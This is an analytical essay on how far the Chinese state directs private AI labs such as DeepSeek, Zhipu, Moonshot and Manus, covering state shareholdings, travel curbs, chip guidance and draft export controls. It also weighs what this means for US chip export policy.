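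Zhipu certainly relies on investors of some kind. By the end of August it had spent all the proceeds of its listing and about 35% of the money it raised in July, a total of HK$15.9 billion. Its revenue in the first half of the year was 954 million yuan (about HK$1.1 billion), almost five times the figure a year earlier but still far less than it was spending.

Public shareholders valued Zhipu at $95 billion in mid-June and MiniMax at $17.7 billion, according to Jiang. The two labs listed in the same month, but Zhipu could raise far more by selling new shares, and it has better-documented state backing. Its high valuation may have nothing to do with the state, but it does show that state shareholders didn't deter investors.

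Moonshot, still unlisted and worth about $30 billion in June, took on new state investors in the summer. 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) found that a technology fund of the National Social Security Fund, China's pension reserve, was among the new shareholders of Moonshot's Beijing company in July. The company's registered capital rose from 1 million to about 1.52 million yuan, so the new shares make up about a third of the total. The pension fund could own a small or large part of that third. A pension reserve mostly needs good returns, so the state is less likely to pass instructions to a lab through it than through the national AI fund.

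The joint House report is right that state money helps the leading labs bear their losses. But about four-fifths of DeepSeek's funding came from sources other than the state, and Zhipu has raised billions on an open market.

### Platform state capitalism

Angela Zhang sees the national fund's investment as more than a subsidy. She and S. Alex Yang of London Business School argue that Beijing manages innovation much as a technology company manages a digital platform. In her essay in The Wire China, she writes that the government first uses subsidies and other incentives to get companies to join, then regulates how they deal with each other and strictly controls how they leave.

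She compares the fund with Alibaba, which has reportedly invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. Alibaba paid for some of those shares with credits for its own cloud service, so the start-ups became its customers. American companies such as Microsoft and Google have made similar investments in labs.

According to Zhang, the national AI fund is interested in DeepSeek because it can help the rest of the Chinese AI industry. If DeepSeek's free models run especially well on Chinese chips, developers worldwide have a reason to buy those chips. The AI fund's money comes from the Big Fund, which exists to make China less dependent on foreign suppliers, so a stake in DeepSeek could serve that purpose even if the shares never made a profit. Zhang therefore thinks it naive to see the investment as simply support for a national champion.

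The amounts support her last point. The fund appears to have invested 2 billion yuan in a company that raised more than 156 billion, far too little to count as a rescue. The investors in the second round also look a bit like a supply chain, since they include the memory-chip maker CXMT and the chip designer GigaDevice as well as SMIC. However, a lab that needs chips has its own good reason to want chipmakers as shareholders, and STAR Market Daily reports that DeepSeek itself wanted investors whose businesses fitted with its own.

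The theory is weakest on how the stake would influence DeepSeek. A start-up can spend Alibaba's cloud credits only at Alibaba, but the national fund seems to have paid in cash, which DeepSeek can spend on Nvidia's chips if it can get them. With 0.4% of the votes, the fund also cannot make DeepSeek prefer one chip to another. The fund could have obtained a private promise about Chinese chips, but none has become public, and DeepSeek's work with Huawei began before the fund invested.

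The fund's special terms, which included votes, may not be better evidence that it wanted a say. The state investor that stayed out of the second round had a rule against investing through Liang's partnerships. The national fund may have had a similar rule and enough standing to get an exception. In that case, its direct stake reflects how officials have to look after public money, and the votes came with the stake.

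Zhang's explanation could still be right about what the fund hopes for. The case for it would be much stronger if DeepSeek now favoured Huawei in ways that cost it money, and labs without the fund's investment didn't. For now, the shareholding is evidence that the fund supports DeepSeek and wants to steer it.

### The price of chips

A simpler explanation for the two rounds is that DeepSeek needed money for computing power. During the four months of the second round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips in China rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, according to 智东西. That is more than five times the price in most countries, because American export controls and a worldwide shortage of memory chips have made these servers scarce. These prices were part of the reason DeepSeek doubled its target during the round.

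If DeepSeek spent all 105.5 billion yuan on such servers, it would get about 44,000 chips, compared with about 56,000 at the earlier price. Liang had complained about the chip ban two years earlier, but by 2026 the ban had also become a financial problem, at least for a company willing to pay five times the normal price.

DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom collapses. Yicai Global attributes part of the increase to overwhelming demand from investors.

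All this explains why DeepSeek sold shares, but not why the state bought them, so it isn't a direct alternative to Zhang's theory. It does undermine one version of that theory, in which state money draws a lab away from Nvidia, because if The Information is right, some of the money that China Mobile and the national AI fund put in was raised to buy American chips.

### Did private money disappear?

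State funds might also have invested because nobody else would. This is plausible for Chinese private equity as a whole, given Zerone's figures and the retreat of Western venture capital. A state fund may well be the only investor left for a young company without a famous model, which could make the fund's conditions hard to refuse. City computing vouchers would also matter more to such a company.

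This account fits DeepSeek poorly, because the company had more offers of investment than it accepted. Technology companies supplied about 42% of the money in the two rounds, more than twice the state's share. Monolith alone invested 10.5 billion yuan, part of it raised from companies outside AI, such as the bubble-tea chain Mixue. Because investors were competing for places, DeepSeek could probably have replaced most of the state's money.

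DeepSeek may have had other reasons to accept state money. Some of the new shareholders are expected to become business partners, and the two phone companies would be useful ones. A founder might also feel safer with state investors who stand to lose money if the government damages the company. No one involved has publicly given either reason.

Foreign money is harder to trace. All 31 new partners in DeepSeek's second round are registered in China, which fits the view that foreigners have withdrawn, but some of the funds among them may manage foreign money. Zhipu's shares trade in Hong Kong, where foreigners can buy them.

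Private investors are now paying less for shares in the labs, however. Zhipu sold new shares at HK$1,588 each in July and HK$714 in September, a fall of 55%. MiniMax's shares have also dropped sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell. If prices keep falling, the next lab that needs tens of billions of yuan for chips may get fewer private offers than DeepSeek did, and state investors will be in a better position to demand something in return.

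## What Beijing can make a private lab do

The national AI fund's few votes in DeepSeek matter little where officials can give the company orders without them, and Chinese law allows this in many situations. Officials have used this power on AI companies and their staff several times since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. Most of the known orders forbid something, such as leaving the country or selling a company to Americans, and none told a lab what to research.

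### The duty to help the intelligence services

Western politicians most often cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017. A Canadian member of parliament read out an English version, recorded on openparliament.ca, which says that "all organizations and citizens shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence agencies". The MP took this to bind all Chinese nationals "at home and abroad". But the passage's mention of work abroad comes from Article 10, which covers where the agencies may operate, not who must help them.

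The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) goes further, claiming that the party announced it would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. The relevant article of the law is worded broadly enough to cover theft but doesn't mention it.

Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the Financial Times that Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law is "often misunderstood" and that Westerners exaggerate the party's influence on companies. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied that earlier calls on ordinary Chinese people to defend the nation against unspecified threats had ended in bloodshed. It concluded that a vague duty is dangerous whatever lawyers say about its limits.

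The 2017 National Intelligence Law lets intelligence officers enter restricted sites, examine private records, question staff and requisition a company's communications equipment. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, points out that the Counterespionage Law and the Cybersecurity Law already gave officials similar powers. A lab would therefore be in much the same position without Article 7 of the 2017 law.

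For an AI lab, the duty under Article 7 most obviously covers data. An officer can describe a request for a foreign user's chat records as intelligence work. It would be harder to describe a lab's choice between two training methods that way, although a lab might not want to challenge such a demand in a Chinese court. There is no public case of the intelligence services using Article 7 on a frontier lab.

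### Permission to launch

Officials routinely apply the rules on chatbots. The internet regulator tests whether the models labs submit answer politically sensitive questions acceptably, and a company can't launch a model that fails. This is compulsion, even if most companies comply without objecting.

The companies did, however, help shape the rules. In April 2023 the regulator published a draft that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard no language model could meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes. Large companies lobbied quietly, especially Baidu, which had just released its Ernie chatbot to a limited group of users. The final version, published three months later, included many of the changes they wanted. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who give this account, still call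 the rules "highly burdensome".

The regulator then approved services faster, with 238 generative AI filings in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan think Beijing had become confident that companies could control their models' output. They also suggest that officials may worry less about chatbots than about social media, because a chatbot's slip about Taiwan or Tiananmen reaches one person, while a post can reach millions.

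Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. These rules affect how labs train models, which have to learn what not to say. But they apply only to services for the public in China, so a lab can study whatever it likes in a model it never offers to the public there.

### Orders and requests since R1

The evidence for what officials have done since January 2025 ranges from published orders to accounts by people whom reporters don't name.

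| Date | Who acted | What they did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Zhejiang province and other authorities | Screened DeepSeek's would-be investors, told headhunters to leave its staff alone; some staff handed in their passports | News reports |
| 2025 | Unnamed authorities | Encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips | Unnamed sources |
| September 2025 | Internet regulator | Told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips | Unnamed sources |
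| 27 April 2026 | Planning commission (NDRC) | Ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus | Published order |
| By May 2026 | Several agencies | Required top AI staff at private companies to get approval for foreign travel | Unnamed sources |
| June and July 2026 | Commerce ministry | Discussed limits on foreign access to the best models | Three unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | State Council | Brought new rules on exit bans into force | Published rules |
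| 16 October 2026 | Commerce and science ministries | Proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required registration at once | Published notice |

### Travel

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had begun by advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips outright. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans but didn't always need permission.

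By May 2026 some AI staff at private companies needed permission to travel. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected, and described the people restricted as a mix of founders, researchers and executives. China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but officials were now applying the practice to private firms and choosing people by their importance to the country, not by rank or employer.

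According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in September that the restrictions had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who needed approval even for short trips. This wasn't a general ban, and it was unclear how many families it covered. The State Council's rules on exit bans took effect the same month. They let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on technology exports in a way that could endanger China's "industrial or technological security", in the wording of The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

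The accounts of the travel approvals rely on anonymous sources, and neither the industry ministry nor the two companies responded to Bloomberg's questions. But the accounts come from several reporters over more than a year, and the published exit rules also support them. The general practice is therefore well supported, though any estimate of its scale is a guess.

No one on the list is known to have refused openly. The harm to the labs is hard to see so far. Bloomberg suggests that the labs may find it harder to recruit and keep people, and that ambitious engineers may now move abroad early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission.

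Travel limits also give officials leverage over a lab in disputes unrelated to travel, because a founder who needs their approval for a family holiday has good reason not to annoy them.

### Chips

The best-documented failure of official pressure involves Huawei's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after it released R1. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but couldn't complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The attempt reportedly delayed the model by months.

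A month earlier, Singer and Sheehan had relayed a different explanation for the delay, that DeepSeek didn't have enough high-end chips. Both explanations could be true, since a company with plenty of Nvidia chips would have had less reason to keep struggling with Huawei's.

Training a model demands much more of the hardware than running it, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and one unreliable connection can stop them all. Adapting a model to run on Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek reportedly did with V4, is therefore a smaller concession than training on them. It requires new low-level software, but a company can write that after training the model on other chips. The adaptation gave officials a flagship model that helps Huawei sell chips, while adding a second supplier for DeepSeek.

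The Financial Times reported that officials "encouraged" DeepSeek to use Chinese chips, which describes steering. If they had ordered it to, DeepSeek's return to Nvidia would have been disobedience, and no one has reported a punishment. Officials may simply have accepted that the Chinese chips weren't good enough.

Officials were blunter about chip purchases. In September 2025 the same newspaper reported that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, and they told their suppliers to stop work. If the report is right, this was compulsion, because the companies gave up chips they had decided to buy. They could bear the loss because the chip was far from Nvidia's best.

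The guidance didn't end demand for Nvidia's products, as the soaring price of its servers in 2026 showed. Beijing wants the labs to buy Chinese chips, but it also wants good models, and for now it seems to tolerate a lot of American hardware.

### Manus

Beijing's clearest use of coercion was against Manus, a company that had already left China. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. It isn't a frontier lab, but a lab's founders might also face the choice of whether to leave China. The founders' start-up, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 they turned it into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, and in late December Meta bought it for about $2 billion.

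The first official response to Meta's Manus deal came on 8 January 2026, when China's commerce ministry announced a review, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in March officials called Manus's two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. Meta maintained that the deal was lawful and expected the review to go well.

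On 27 April, China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) prohibited Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the order as a one-line statement. The NDRC gave no reasons. O'Melveny, an American law firm, noticed that the order refers to the Manus "project" and not to any legal entity, apparently to cover the Chinese business behind the Singapore-registered company. The firm thinks the NDRC relied on China's rules for reviewing foreign investment on security grounds.

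Trivium China (2026) could not tell how Beijing claimed jurisdiction or what it would do if Meta ignored the order, but Meta was reportedly already preparing to comply. The most likely reason is that the founders couldn't leave China. A buyer of a start-up mostly wants its people, and the founders were the two most important.

Separating Manus from Meta took months. In August Manus told some users that it would delete anything they had created since Meta bought the company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By September the founders were running Manus again. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder, but the company's ownership was still unsettled.

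This was compulsion, since the buyer objected before giving way and the start-up lost a sale at four times its previous valuation. The order is public, but reports of the exit ban on the founders come from unnamed sources. Many governments block foreign takeovers on security grounds, and the United States has a committee to review them, but keeping founders in the country during a review is much harsher.

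Pearson and her co-authors would have predicted the result, since the party regards the technology as vital and a foreigner was about to own it. Other founders also have reason to take note, because Reuters reported that Beijing had opened investigations into whether several start-ups that moved abroad had broken export rules.

### Foreign access to the best models

In July 2026 Beijing appeared to be considering limits on foreign access to the labs' most advanced models, both closed and open. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), reported that the commerce ministry had discussed such limits in meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to one of Reuters' three sources, officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and of restricting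 who may fund start-ups.

A month or two earlier, Chinese legal experts had proposed something similar at a roundtable, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and labs would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models inside the country.

The proposal that the government published in October was much milder. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice by the commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. It leaves out anything already public through open-source release or academic papers. In a question-and-answer session published with the notice, a commerce ministry spokesperson explained how the controls would work:

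- Companies could not export AI systems that write and vary malicious code by themselves.
- They would need a licence for some other technologies, such as AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities.
- Releasing a restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence, more or less as soon as the company applies.
- Foreigners could go on using Chinese models through apps, websites and paid connections without any licence.
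- Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, with an automatic licence in lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud.

The spokesperson also said the ministries had consulted the main companies beforehand. Nobody outside knows what the companies asked for, but the draft protects their sales of model access to foreign customers and the release of weights that wins them users. In 2023, too, a strict first idea became milder after companies gave their views. The July report was about early discussions, though, so officials may never have been committed to the harsher version.

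Comments closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before transferring or licensing any of the 40 technologies abroad, and must state the recipient, intended use and expected price. These requirements suit a sale better than a free download. But according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also went public around then. In early December, a Chinese model still led the open-weight rankings.

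The labs have had to do some paperwork and, less visibly, have lost the freedom to publish without telling anyone. A ministry that issues licences automatically can stop doing so, and it will have a record of who exports what. An end to automatic licensing would matter most for a model that is unusually good at hacking, because the draft singles out such abilities and a lab can't easily remove them from a general-purpose model.

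### Why the pressure rises and falls

In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan described a cycle in which Beijing tightens its control when it rates China's technology highly and the economy is doing well, and loosens it when conditions worsen. In 2021, Chinese companies led the world in face recognition, the economy grew by 8.4%, and officials felt secure enough to crack down. They had already halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant, and that year they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT's release had embarrassed Chinese developers and growth for the year was only 3.1%. The regulator then became willing to rewrite its chatbot rules.

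Singer and Sheehan saw early signs that Beijing was tightening control after R1, mostly around DeepSeek, when China's AI was strong but its economy was still weak. They wrote that Beijing might impose more control if the economy improved.

Beijing tightened control without much of an economic recovery. Growth was 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), compared with the 5.4% that Singer and Sheehan give for 2023, midway through the permissive period. Their prediction about control has held, but growth seems to have mattered less than they expected.

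A rival explanation is that Beijing tightened control out of fear. Two of Reuters' sources said officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and about Washington using it against China. On Singer and Sheehan's account, however, a government that felt behind should have loosened control. Perhaps Beijing was both confident and afraid, since it would hold engineers' passports only if it thought their work was good and that someone could take it away.

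The kind of control has also changed. From 2020 to 2022, officials targeted the companies' market power and the content on their apps. The 2026 measures mainly aim to stop people, companies and technology from leaving. Pressure at home has been lighter, as DeepSeek's uncontested price cut suggests. The government has made it harder for researchers to go abroad while readily approving their models, so a single scale from loose to tight doesn't describe its control well.

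### How close the orders come to research

Beijing pushed labs to use Huawei's chips but did not force them to. The Manus order was compulsory, as are the travel approvals and the chatbot rules. The guidance against Nvidia's chip was also compulsory if the newspaper's sources were right. October's registration rule is compulsory too, but so far it has required only information, not a change of plan.

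Nothing in the public record since R1 amounts to Beijing commanding a private lab. The attempt to train on Ascend chips comes closest, because it affected how DeepSeek did its central work. But officials were choosing DeepSeek's chips, not its goals, and the company went back to its earlier chips when training on Ascend failed.

The draft export controls could bring the state closer to commanding private labs. They would give the commerce ministry a say over some releases abroad, and deciding which models a lab may release is one of the signs of command. If the ministry began to refuse licences for ordinary general-purpose models, or to demand changes before granting them, it would be making one of a lab's most important decisions.

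Officials could also affect research through the data that labs train on. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, says Gizmodo reported in September that the internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude. The regulator may only care about users' privacy. But collecting Claude's answers to real questions is also a way to distil it, so an order to stop sending it prompts would take away a training method. The report is second-hand, and no such order has become public.

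Officials may have given labs instructions that never became public, but probably not many. An official can stop an engineer at the airport without understanding the engineer's work, but telling a lab which experiment to run next requires knowing more about it than the lab does, and the labs employ most of the people in China who might know enough.

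## Does the case for export controls need a state-directed China?

The United States limits chip sales to China because it expects the Chinese state to benefit from what Chinese companies do with the chips. The state can benefit without choosing a lab's research, so the lack of public evidence that Beijing commands the labs leaves most of the case for export controls intact. That case has three premises:

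1. Advanced AI has military value.
2. The Chinese state can obtain what a Chinese lab has.
3. What the United States gains by slowing the labs is worth more than what the controls cost it.

Few people in the debate dispute AI's military value, which the hacking capabilities of the newest Chinese models have made harder to deny. The disagreement about who runs the labs is mostly about what the state can obtain from them, and US officials have made both weaker and stronger claims about this.

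### What officials have claimed since 2022

The Commerce Department restricted chip sales in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, when officials were thinking mostly of supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, radar jamming and mass surveillance among the uses they feared.

They wrote that Beijing spends heavily "to eliminate barriers between China's civilian research and commercial sectors, and its military", and that this made it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". This last point is about what Americans can know. An exporter who can't tell a games company from a front for a weapons institute has reason to be careful with both, even if the games company is honest.

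A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) focused on AI models, stating that China wants chips for them "to further its goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States". It didn't distinguish between the government, which has that goal, and the companies that build most of the models.

The claims from Congress in 2026 are stronger. In April the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that capabilities acquired through fraud and grey markets are "systematically absorbed into military, intelligence, and public security programs". It attributed this to military-civil fusion but named no lab or military programme. If the committee is right, such transfers are already routine, but the case for chip controls requires only that they be possible.

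In the Commerce Department's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), officials again focused on what could happen, warning that large amounts of computing power can produce models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities".

### Compulsion or a download is enough

Even if Moonshot's founder had never taken public money or met an official, China's armed forces could still download the company's open-weight models, and its security services could still demand an unreleased model or time on the company's chips. Evidence that founders started the labs for their own reasons therefore doesn't refute the premise that Beijing can obtain the labs' models and computing power.

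Lin thinks market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does, but he grants that Beijing has the legal means to compel companies. He objects that Washington based its response on the assumption that China's AI progress reflects deliberate industrial policy. That may well be true of the speeches and hearings. But for chip controls, Beijing's power to compel companies matters more than whether industrial policy produced that progress.

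Open access to Chinese models is a weaker argument for the controls than state compulsion of the labs, because the Chinese armed forces can also download American models, as researchers linked to them did with Meta's Llama. In early December 2026 the best American open-weight model was only about three months behind the best Chinese one, so the armed forces would lose about three months on freely available models if every Chinese lab stopped releasing its own. They would lose more if they couldn't get the chips to run them, which is a reason to restrict chips whatever the labs do.

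The evidence of private initiative is relevant to how large the threat is. Adapting a general-purpose model to a military task takes work, and a lab that sends engineers to help gives an army much more than a lab that only publishes its weights. Someone who agrees with Kania and Laskai that military-civil fusion has fallen short of its goals could accept that Beijing can obtain any model it wants, but doubt that the army would quickly make good use of it, and so think the controls achieve less.

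### Measures that need stronger evidence

Beijing's legal power covers every company in China, so it isn't a reason for Washington to put one lab on the Entity List rather than another. The House Select Committee recommended that Congress direct the Commerce Department to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for distilling American models. It called the distillation "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed".

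A lab that used thousands of fake accounts to copy American models might deserve a listing even if no Chinese official had heard of it, because the legal test is about American interests. But "strategically directed" is a claim about the Chinese state, and it goes well beyond the security agencies' statement five months later that Beijing was probably aware.

From October 2022, US officials applied a presumption of denial to most requests to send the restricted chips to China, which means they refused a request unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. To justify this, they have to think that an ordinary buyer, such as a retailer that wants a better customer service assistant, is risky enough to turn down by default. That risk depends in part on whether Beijing could take the retailer's chips and how likely it would be to do so.

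The Commerce Department has weighed that likelihood. In 2022 it exempted some chip factories in China from the presumption if their owners were from the United States or certain friendly countries, although the Chinese police have as much power over those factories as over any others. In November 2026 it exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because these "do not pose the same national security threat". If the Chinese state can give ByteDance orders, it could tell the company to train a military model on the chips used for those systems, although this would break the American rule. Officials evidently thought this risk was low enough to accept, or that the cost to business was too high. How independently Chinese companies behave is relevant to such judgements.

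Bans on using Chinese models rest on a different worry, that Beijing could reach Americans through a lab's product. Beijing's power to compel a lab justifies caution in critical infrastructure. But stopping Airbnb from running a downloaded copy of Alibaba's Qwen would require evidence that the model itself behaves harmfully, because Beijing's ability to obtain the model doesn't show how it would affect Airbnb's guests.

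### From refusal to sales and part of the way back

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial |
| October 2023 | Revised the technical limits and covered more countries, where it judged buyers by the location of their headquarters |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that it abandoned in May without ever enforcing it |
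| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20 |
| July 2025 | Promised to grant licences for the H20 |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China |
| January 2026 | Replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres |

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the 2023 export limits. The US government blocked sales of the chip, allowed them again about three months later, and in August 2025 arranged to take 15% of the revenue.

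President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January.

Independent laboratories in the United States must test the chips first, and the buyer must screen its own customers. Officials still presume that they will refuse requests to transfer the same chips within China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

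At first Beijing seemed reluctant to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said China was "rejecting" them (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). But in late January 2026, Beijing reportedly approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which could bring more than 400,000 of the chips to China's leading AI companies.

By November 2026 American officials had approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). All three are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The commentary also cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so if most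 of the licensed chips were H200s, Washington approved more computing power in under a year than smugglers had delivered in three years, although the approved chips may not all have been delivered.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. The House Select Committee cites reports that Alibaba was training its newest Qwen models in South-East Asia and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that such remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing. Epoch AI's estimate implies that smuggled chips supply about a third. The two groups may not have measured the same total, but remote access and smuggling together could account for more than half.

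The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as the Commerce Department acknowledged in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing to companies with headquarters in China.

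Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of the government's measure of processing power. About 570 chips at the performance ceiling of January's H200 rule would reach it. Officials will review each application individually, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Officials can apply the rule without settling who directs DeepSeek, because it depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A lab that its founder controls therefore gets the same treatment as a state institute. Critics have objected instead that, as *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* points out, the rule covers shipping the hardware but not renting it. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department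 license renting as well, but the Senate hasn't passed it.

### The argument for selling chips

If Chinese labs are mostly ordinary businesses, Washington could sell them chips a generation behind the best and screen each buyer for military links. Officials made part of this argument for selling the H200. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, said that selling it "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

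Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American ones. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the New York research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, presents this as the main case against tighter controls. Nvidia would earn a lot from selling chips to China, but the argument could still be right.

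Screening buyers is difficult. The New York Times found that the Commerce Department had cleared H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese firm with an empty registered address and links to a sanctioned investment fund. Checking after delivery is also difficult. American inspectors of chipmaking machines need permission from the Chinese authorities, may wait months for it, and travel with Chinese security escorts. Chips are much easier to move than those machines. Beijing could also order even an honest buyer to act on its behalf after the sale.

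The House Select Committee adds that making H200s for China uses scarce memory and factory capacity that American companies want. If so, the United States loses less by refusing to sell than it seems to, because Nvidia could use the same capacity to supply other customers.

Huang's argument also depends on Chinese companies being free to keep choosing Nvidia. Beijing reportedly told large companies in 2025 to stop buying one Nvidia chip, and it decided which of them could buy the H200. Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, said of such imports, "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." If Beijing allows the purchases only until Huawei's chips are good enough, they won't keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia for long.

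Export controls make sense even if Beijing doesn't direct the labs, as long as it could take what they have. The case for selling chips to keep China dependent on them relies more heavily on the labs acting independently, because it holds only if Beijing can't or won't make them switch to Chinese chips.

### Did the controls bring the labs and the state together?

Some critics think the controls helped create the close relationship between the Chinese state and AI labs that supporters of the controls fear. DeepSeek's history fits this fairly well. In 2021 its parent, High-Flyer, could buy Nvidia chips without help from officials. After Washington restricted those chips in October 2022, Liang complained about the bans, and officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips. The high price of Nvidia servers also became one reason to raise money, some of it from state investors.

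The controls may also have given China's spies a way to help the labs, which could otherwise buy whatever chips they liked from Nvidia. The New York Times reported in November that the Ministry of State Security, the main intelligence service, had made evading controls on AI technology a national priority. If the report is accurate, the state is helping companies get American chips while urging them to use Chinese ones.

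Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before Washington restricted AI chip exports to the whole of China in 2022. The House Select Committee traces the policy to the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 and the national AI plan of 2017. Beijing had also begun its crackdown on the big internet companies in 2020. Officials would probably have taken an interest in a lab as famous as DeepSeek under any American policy.

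The order of events shows what Beijing wanted, but not why the labs went along. Hao Chen estimates that after seven years of the self-reliance policy, Chinese suppliers still had less than 10% of the country's AI chip market. Four years of controls later, they had nearly half. The controls don't explain the whole shift, because Chinese chips also improved in that time and Beijing discouraged some purchases from Nvidia. But it is hard to believe that Chinese companies would have moved so far from the best supplier if they could still have bought its best products.

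The evidence on Beijing's control of people and ownership is different. Washington relaxed its chip policy in January 2026. Over the next ten months, Beijing extended its travel approval requirement to staff at private AI companies, forced Meta to give up Manus, and let state funds and companies buy into DeepSeek. If American pressure were the main reason Beijing was tightening its hold, one would expect at least a pause. This test is imperfect because the relaxation didn't cover Nvidia's best chips. But the fight over Manus was about who could own a Chinese start-up's technology, and Manus had little need of smuggled chips because it mostly builds on other companies' models.

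Comparing labs would help separate the two explanations. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, while Moonshot and MiniMax have apparently not been added. If the controls drive labs towards the state, Z.ai should have moved further towards Chinese chips and state money since then. It does run its models on Chinese chips, but it had local government shareholders before it was added to the Entity List, so American policy can't explain all of its ties to the state.

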